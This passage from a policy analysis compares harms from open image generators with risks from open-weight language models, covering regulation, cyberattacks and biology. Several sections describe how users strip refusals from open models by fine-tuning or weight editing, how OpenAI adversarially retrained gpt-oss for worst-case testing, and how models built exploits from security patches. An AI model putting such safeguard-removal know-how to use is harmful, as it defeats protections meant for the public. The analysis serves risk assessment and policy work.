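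These two conclusions are consistent largely because of the report's scope. President Biden commissioned the report in an executive order on "dual-use" models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. In practice, NTIA used a threshold of 10 billion. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, less than a tenth of that, and NTIA knew of no open image generator above the threshold. NTIA observed that a restriction based on this threshold would miss the models people were using to make CSAM and NCII.

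NTIA also set three conditions that a risk had to meet to count as marginal:

1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, including AI models below the size threshold.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

According to NTIA, the abuse of Stable Diffusion meets the first condition. It can't meet the second, because Stable Diffusion is one of the smaller models in the baseline. The third excludes anything people can already do with the copies they have, which makes sense for a rule about future releases. Under these conditions, no amount of proven harm from small image models could have justified restricting large ones. The recommendation therefore doesn't imply that NTIA found the harm tolerable.

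The advocacy group Public Knowledge summarised NTIA's report as finding insufficient evidence to justify restrictions. That is accurate, but it leaves out that NTIA declined to rule out future restrictions. NTIA also wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model.

Monitoring works only if the government notices a danger in time. NTIA proposed watching the leading closed models because open models tend to reach similar abilities within months or years. In 2022, this approach would have given about four months' notice, the time between the announcement of DALL·E 2 and the release of Stable Diffusion. It would have given little warning of the add-on tools that later let people target private individuals.

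The size threshold is now less of an obstacle to covering such models. Kamachee and colleagues list a Wan video model with 14 billion parameters, so NTIA could no longer treat sexual imagery as a problem limited to models too small for its report.

### Government action since 2025

Britain has acted on AI models built for abuse and on model testing. In November 2025 the government proposed letting designated bodies test whether AI models can produce CSAM. The IWF welcomed the plan in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’*, but points out that companies still have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results.

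Possessing a model made for CSAM was due to become an offence on 29 June 2026, according to *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) from YJLC, a British youth justice centre. The offence is aimed at models that someone has made or adapted for that purpose, so it puts little pressure on the developers of general models. YJLC describes it as covering models that "can create" CSAM, but a law that broad would cover anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

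Arkansas went further in April 2025 with Act 827, which Kamachee and colleagues quote. The law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards against that use. It rests on the critics' premise that developers can take useful precautions before release.

The state law is also a small test of the prediction that liability would end open releases. Companies have continued to publish the weights of image and video models since it passed. But the law applies in only one state and requires only reasonable safeguards, which is much milder than liability for everything users do. The EU's ban on nudification tools will be a better test because the market is much larger, but it is too new to show whether developers will stop offering open weights in Europe.

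## Lessons that carry over to open-weight language models

The safety filter released with Stable Diffusion was a separate program that users could turn off. Developers of open language models usually train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, so this safeguard is part of the weights. That makes it harder to remove, but many people have removed it.

### Models with the refusals removed

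People remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it to comply or by editing the weights that produce them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Uploaders had compressed the copies to run on ordinary computers. The figures are approximate because a language model classified the uploads and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

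Other researchers have also found thousands of models with their safeguards removed. According to 10a Labs, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 in 2025, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, identified about 11,000. These totals aren't directly comparable because the researchers searched differently. Sokhansanj also tested the models and found that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests, so the removal is often incomplete.

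The image hubs hold far more files. Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, and Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's own figure of 446,000 adapters trained that year for all purposes. But an adapter of an actress is useful only to people who want pictures of her. One language model without refusals can answer anyone's questions on any subject, so a few thousand are more than enough for everyone who wants one.

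Language models reach users in much the same way as image models. Of the people who removed refusals, 61 percent published a single model, while three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged copies. One of those accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models are still circulating. A commercial AI service also paid for a model with its refusals removed, and hobbyists then published 73 repackaged versions of it.

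Removing refusals from language models became easier, as copying a face did in 2022. Until late 2025, it took some knowledge of how the models work. Then a programmer released a tool that does it with one command, and the number of new models with refusals removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

None of this shows how much harm the models do. Some people remove refusals because they want to write sexual fiction or test their own company's security, or because the original model refused harmless questions. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built to use such models and classed 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. Most of the 1,643 applications had a small audience. Together they had about 11,600 "stars", which users give to projects they like, or roughly seven each.

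### Testing the version people will make

If users can remove the refusals, a developer who tests only the released model may badly underestimate what people could do with it. OpenAI tried to address this before it released the weights of its language model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers made the model as dangerous as they could.

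OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more common. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. Its general abilities did not decline. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

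One biology test shows why the modified version matters. On questions requiring long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version scored higher than human experts. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The researchers compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same.

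The hacking version improved little. Its gains on the hardest puzzles were small enough to be due to chance, and it did worse than o3 throughout. Neither model could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach the "High" level in either field. The company also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss. METR (2025), an outside evaluation group, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

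Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison with other open models. They retrained only their own model, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with the other models as released. The other models would probably have scored higher if they had been retrained the same way, and gpt-oss would then have added even less to what people could already do. But without that retraining, nobody knew how dangerous the existing open models could become.

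The result is also tied to 2025, when o3 was a reasonable basis for comparison. Models have improved a great deal since, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level. They also warned that a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any one of them making a clear difference, as in the earlier example of the 18 developers.

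Few other developers had followed OpenAI by late 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language model families from that year, and of six image and video models that people often use for deepfakes.

| Safety measure | Language models whose reports mention it (of 10) | Image and video models whose reports mention it (of 6) |
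|---|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist later modification | 0 | 0 |
| Testing modified versions | 1 (gpt-oss) | 0 |
| Releasing in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 | 0 |

Developers may have taken measures they didn't report, and the measures they did report may not have worked. Still, the developers of language models had evidently learned little from the image models, since most of them reported no more about modified versions than Stability AI had in 2022.

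There are some signs of change. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that reported none of the five measures for its 2025 model, has since written voluntary guidelines with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) treats tests of maliciously retrained versions as a necessary step before an open release, and recommends judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. It also points out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves, as happened with image models.

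The guidelines sort models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model if the risk is acceptable even for modified versions. They should release a yellow-zone model to a limited group first, or keep it on their own service while testing continues. They should not release a red-zone model. Z.AI followed something like the yellow-zone procedure with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It gave the model to selected security partners, then offered it more widely as a service, and published the weights last.

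The guidelines also advise treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can monitor or withdraw it. They don't give a number for how much lower, and leave this to an overall judgment that includes how well society could cope with misuse. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has a lot of room to decide that it belongs in the green zone. It is too early to tell how many companies will follow the guidelines.

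### Knowledge that a model never learned

Experiments with language models support the view OpenAI's researchers took in 2022 that it is hard to make a model forget. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed attempts to make a finished model forget. For open models, it is more useful to ask how hard it is to teach a model something its developer kept out of the training data.

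In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the text and the others after removing documents related to biological threats.

The simplest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 percent from a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage, which kept many harmless ones and lowered the share removed from that stage to 4.96 percent. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

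The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best of those safeguards failed quickly even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles left the filtered models as ignorant of biological threats as before.

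Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still not very much, since it took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can do 100 steps can probably do thousands. They think finding the right training text may be a bigger obstacle. The collection they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000, and it contained only fairly harmless material as a substitute for dangerous material. An attacker would need experts to put together a dangerous collection.

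The filter has a more basic weakness. When the researchers gave a filtered model a short scientific text containing the answer, it did well on questions it could not otherwise answer. A model that can search the web could find such texts itself. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped. But no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. If the information is that easy to find, however, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little.

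The experiment also used only small models that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and only multiple-choice and similar short tests. It doesn't show that removing the harmful text would work as well for a much larger model, which may be able to infer more from the harmless text that remains.

These results look very different from those of Creţu and colleagues, who found that brief fine-tuning undid most of a filter's effect in an image model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. This could also explain the image result. A model can learn what a person or an object looks like from a few pictures and combine it with everything else it can draw, whereas expertise in virology consists of many separate facts.

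To work, a filter must also remove most of the material it targets. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two did about equally well on biology, apparently because half of a very large dataset is still enough to learn from.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of hacking

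Biology is fairly easy to filter, because most users never need a language model that knows how to handle dangerous viruses. Hacking is much harder to filter, because attacking a program involves reading code, finding mistakes in it, writing more code and debugging it, all of which programmers also want a model to do. In their review, Casper and colleagues listed how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

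In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

Removing the material about attacks from the training data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the score would otherwise have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the removal took away only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The rest apparently came from training on other things. This strongly suggests that a model can become good at hacking largely by becoming good at programming and carrying out long tasks, and that a developer can't prevent this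 just by leaving out material about attacks.

How one judges the release depends on which model it is compared with. Kimi K3.1 Pro is somewhat less useful to attackers than the same model without the removal, but far more useful to them than the model Moonshot had already released. Attackers can also try again after a failure, so the difference between 81 and 90.5 percent matters less in practice.

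Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't a clean test of what happens when a model never learns something. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot therefore probably removed the material from that later stage, after the base had been trained on whatever was in the original data. The figures also come from the company's launch announcement, not a full technical report. They don't show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by fine-tuning the published weights, which is the most important measurement for an open model.

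Moonshot did more than most developers. It measured its new Kimi model's hacking ability, reduced it before releasing the weights and published the result, although the reduced score was still high. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to reduce this ability to growing fears that more autonomous AI could make hacking much easier.

### Cheap access and the cyberattacks of 2026

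In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software weaknesses to be low, and they knew of no attackers who had succeeded with an open model. That had changed by late 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

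Nobody seems to know what share of these attacks used open weights. An attacked company usually can't tell which model generated the intruder's commands, and the developer of an open model has no records to search.

The NCSC's account supports the claim that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show that the attacks would have stopped without them. Attackers can also buy resold access, presumably to closed models in most cases. They seem to have used whatever was cheap and easy to get, as people making fake nudes did.

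The applications that 10a Labs counted fit this pattern. People published about 30 new ones a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the one-command tool multiplied the number of models without refusals, and coincided with the growth of a service that made such models easy to download and run. This is only a correlation, and language models were also becoming more capable at the time. But it suggests that, as with image models, how easy a model is to get and run affects its use more than how many similar models are on a hub.

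It is less clear that the new attackers lack skill. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not as new in kind. Experienced criminals who automate their work would produce that pattern, and so would beginners who let an AI agent do most of it. There is better evidence about the skill of people who make fake nudes, because researchers have interviewed them and watched newcomers learn on forums. No similar research seems to exist yet on the attackers of 2026.

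Easy access to software also matters less when the software can't carry out the difficult steps. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access did not make novices any more likely to complete the core tasks. An AI agent, by contrast, can carry out much of a cyberattack itself.

As Kapoor and colleagues expected, defenders can still do a lot to protect themselves. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But organisations that don't follow such practice are still vulnerable, and cheap automated attacks make it worthwhile for criminals to look for them.

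## Where the precedent fails for open-weight language models

Some differences between language models and the image models of 2022 make the open release of a language model less dangerous than the precedent suggests, while others make it more dangerous or make the danger harder to notice in time.

### Rare disasters and quiet years

The abuse of Stable Diffusion became apparent quickly. If a release leads to 1,000 visible incidents a year, or about 19 a week, and the incidents are independent, the chance of a week without any is less than one in 100 million. Even one week without an incident would be strong evidence that the model was causing much less harm than that.

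Now suppose that an open language model adds a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without one is

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99, or 99%.

If an open-weight language model added a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that killed a million people, the risk would amount to an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Yet it would take nearly 700 years to have an even chance of seeing one such catastrophe. Someone who at first thought it equally likely that the model added this risk or none should still put the chance that it adds the risk at 49.75 percent after ten years without a catastrophe. Waiting for visible harm would therefore tell people almost nothing here, though it told them a lot about image models. This is a reason for more caution than the image record alone would suggest.

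One objection is that the 0.1 percent figure is invented, and that multiplying a small made-up probability by an enormous harm can justify banning almost anything. That is a good reason to ask for other evidence, such as trials of how much models help attackers. Smaller attacks are also relevant, since they tend to be more common than large disasters. If there were 100 failed or minor attacks for every catastrophe, and people noticed them, the chance of seeing at least one in a given year would be about 10 percent. Ten years without any would then happen only about 35 percent of the time, so the absence of even botched attempts is some evidence of safety. But that evidence applies to the models people had during those years, and newer models may be far more capable.

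Cyberattacks are much more common than biological attacks, so evidence about them builds up faster, but people can still draw conclusions too early. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusually strong hacking skills, and some commentators warned of disaster if criminals got hold of it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier post arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked. The evidence was that Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights came out.

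A wave of critical flaws in widely used software then became public in October. Lambert, who defends open models, largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. A month was too short to settle the question, and the October disclosures don't settle it either, because a disclosed flaw is not an attack and people can also find flaws with closed models.

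### The steps that remain

The precedent from image models probably overstates the risk for biology, because someone with instructions for a weapon still needs materials, laboratory skill and time. A model might help with those too, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule that out.

The remaining steps are a much weaker barrier to cyberattacks, because an AI agent can carry out many of them itself. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at the research group Epoch AI tested this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. The patch gap is the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. An attacker can use that time to study the fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have it yet. This used to take a lot of expertise.

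According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 published fixes for the web browser Firefox. In an offline test, the model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It did this for six recent Firefox versions, at about $1,000 each and without human input. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

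Lambert points out that such a program is only one step in an attack, because the attacker still has to put the page online and wait for people to visit it. But criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades, and doing so is much easier than growing and spreading a virus.

Longer attacks were still difficult for open models in mid-2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, stalled at around step 11. The network had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. But a full-length run cost only about $46, so an attacker could afford to try many times.

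### Hardware

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), about 3,500 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of more than 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. That is 1.5 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that, for the largest open models, the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

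But a user doesn't have to own the hardware. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model. Moonshot can watch for misuse on its own service. Once the weights are public, though, other companies can offer the same model with less supervision, and a criminal group can rent servers and run it privately.

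Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. If that still holds, a home computer in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best ones of late 2025. Hardware requirements therefore delay widespread access to a dangerous ability by perhaps a year, but don't prevent it.

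Rented hardware gives the authorities an opportunity they never had with image models on home computers, because the company that owns the servers has the customer's account and payment records and can cut the customer off. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies specialising in hosting models know which ones their customers use, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. This only works if hosts cooperate, and a criminal can look for one that doesn't.

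### Attack and defence

The harm done with open image generators is an unfairly pessimistic precedent for open language models, mainly because language models can also help potential victims defend themselves. A model that can find a flaw in a program is useful to the program's owner as well as to an attacker, while an image generator does almost nothing to protect the people depicted in fake nudes.

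Firefox is one of the best-documented examples of both uses. Working with its developer, Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser for flaws and found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla later got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.)

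However, attackers can learn from the same fixes. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working attacks from eight of them by itself. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Fixing more flaws therefore also gives attackers more clues they can use until users install the updates.

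Whether open-weight language models help attackers or defenders more depends heavily on how quickly software updates reach people. Browsers mostly update themselves, while a hospital may run old equipment for years. Software makers with good security teams probably gain more from these models than attackers do. Organisations that update slowly probably lose, at least for the next few years. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show which effect is larger overall.

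The Firefox example is also limited evidence for open weights, because the flaws were found with closed models and Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview when most attackers did not. Language models' usefulness to defenders is therefore not enough to justify publishing their weights. Open models would need to help defenders whom closed services don't serve well, such as organisations that can't send their code to another company or don't want to depend on one.

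Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Delangue's argument is convincing for a technology company with skilled engineers, but many of the organisations most at risk have no such staff.

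Defenders have less of an advantage in biology than in software, where they can send out an update. Even a fast vaccine programme takes months.

### Separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge

Most people who use an image generator would lose little if it could not draw nudes. Dangerous science and programming might be much harder to remove from a language model, since they overlap with knowledge that people value. The filtering results described earlier support this more strongly for programming than for biology. It also matters whether the removal lasts once other people have the weights.

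| What the developer removes | Loss to ordinary users | How well the removal lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content in image models | Small for most uses; FLUX.2 remained among the most capable open models | Probably poorly; in tests with harmless stand-ins, brief fine-tuning restored most of what filtering had removed |
| Knowledge of biological threats | None seen on unrelated subjects, in tests of small models | Fairly well under fine-tuning, but poorly if the model can look the information up |
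| Hacking skills | Probably large, because attackers and programmers need many of the same skills | Unknown; removing attack material from training cost Kimi K3.1 Pro only about a sixth of its improvement |

A developer of an open language model may be able to reduce biological risk more durably than a developer of an image model can prevent sexual abuse. The precedent therefore overstates the difficulty of reducing biological risk, provided that developers actually filter their data. It understates the difficulty of reducing hacking risk, because developers have no comparable way to remove the ability and keep the product. Bengio and colleagues likewise give programming as a case where limiting an ability can conflict with a company's commercial aims.

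The main objection to filtering out biology is that some scientists need the removed knowledge to study diseases. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But they widely use language models to review literature, write and program, and a narrow filter would not affect most of that work. A virologist who needs more could use a closed service that checks who its users are.

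### What withholding a model would cost

Society probably loses more when a language model is withheld than when an image generator is, because people use text and code in far more kinds of work. Some benefits require access to the weights. For example, Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed service's safety filters can make some research impossible, such as simulating toxic behaviour online. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. It lists these benefits without estimating their size.

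Open models are also cheap. AISI calculated that, on hacking tasks both models always solved, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so attackers benefit from the lower prices too.

An assessment of a release should measure its benefits and risks against the same baseline. If a developer argues that its model adds little danger because similar models already exist, withholding it also deprives people of little, since they can use those models instead. Likewise, a critic who counts only the harm that one more release adds should weigh it against the benefits that release adds, not the benefits of open models as a whole.

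### The gap between open and closed models

Much therefore depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives Epoch AI's latest general estimate. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six when they required the open model to have the higher score.

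Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 tests, supports the first reason. It found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

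The newest figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days behind.

In hacking, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry estimated the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The gap can look smaller on a single test. For example, GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

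People can use a short gap between closed and open models to argue for or against open weights. Supporters' argument that a new open model adds little, because closed models could do the same things months earlier, is persuasive only if criminals could already misuse those closed models. If the closed companies' safeguards work, the open release gives criminals an ability they did not have. If criminals can easily buy resold access to closed models, as some attackers did in 2026, the release adds much less.

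A critic can reply that a short gap leaves little time to prepare, which is how AISI interprets it. Suppose a closed model becomes able to exploit a certain kind of flaw in January, and an open model can do the same six months later. A software company that fixes its products within a month is ready in time. A hospital that needs a year is exposed for six months. Axios reports that Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. A two-week delay would shorten the hospital's exposure from 26 weeks to 24.

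A gap of a few months helps even less against biological threats if the necessary preparations, such as better screening of DNA orders and larger stocks of protective equipment, take years.

### Two bad inferences

Society's ability to cope with open image models does not show that it will cope with open language models. Fake nudes did severe harm to individuals but never endangered the institutions that eventually responded. A large epidemic could overwhelm the hospitals and governments that would have to respond to it. Saying that society "coped" also overlooks the people in the pictures, many of whom got no help for years.

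The harm from open image models does not show that open language models will go badly. Stable Diffusion's training data enabled it to produce sexual images, it ran on home computers, its users could cause harm without any further difficult steps, and its victims had no good defence. A language model shares almost none of these features if it lacks detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, needs a rack of servers and leaves its user still needing a laboratory. An agent that can cheaply break into a hospital's outdated systems shares several. The precedent is therefore a better guide to hacking than to biological weapons, where a lack of recorded harm is also least reassuring.
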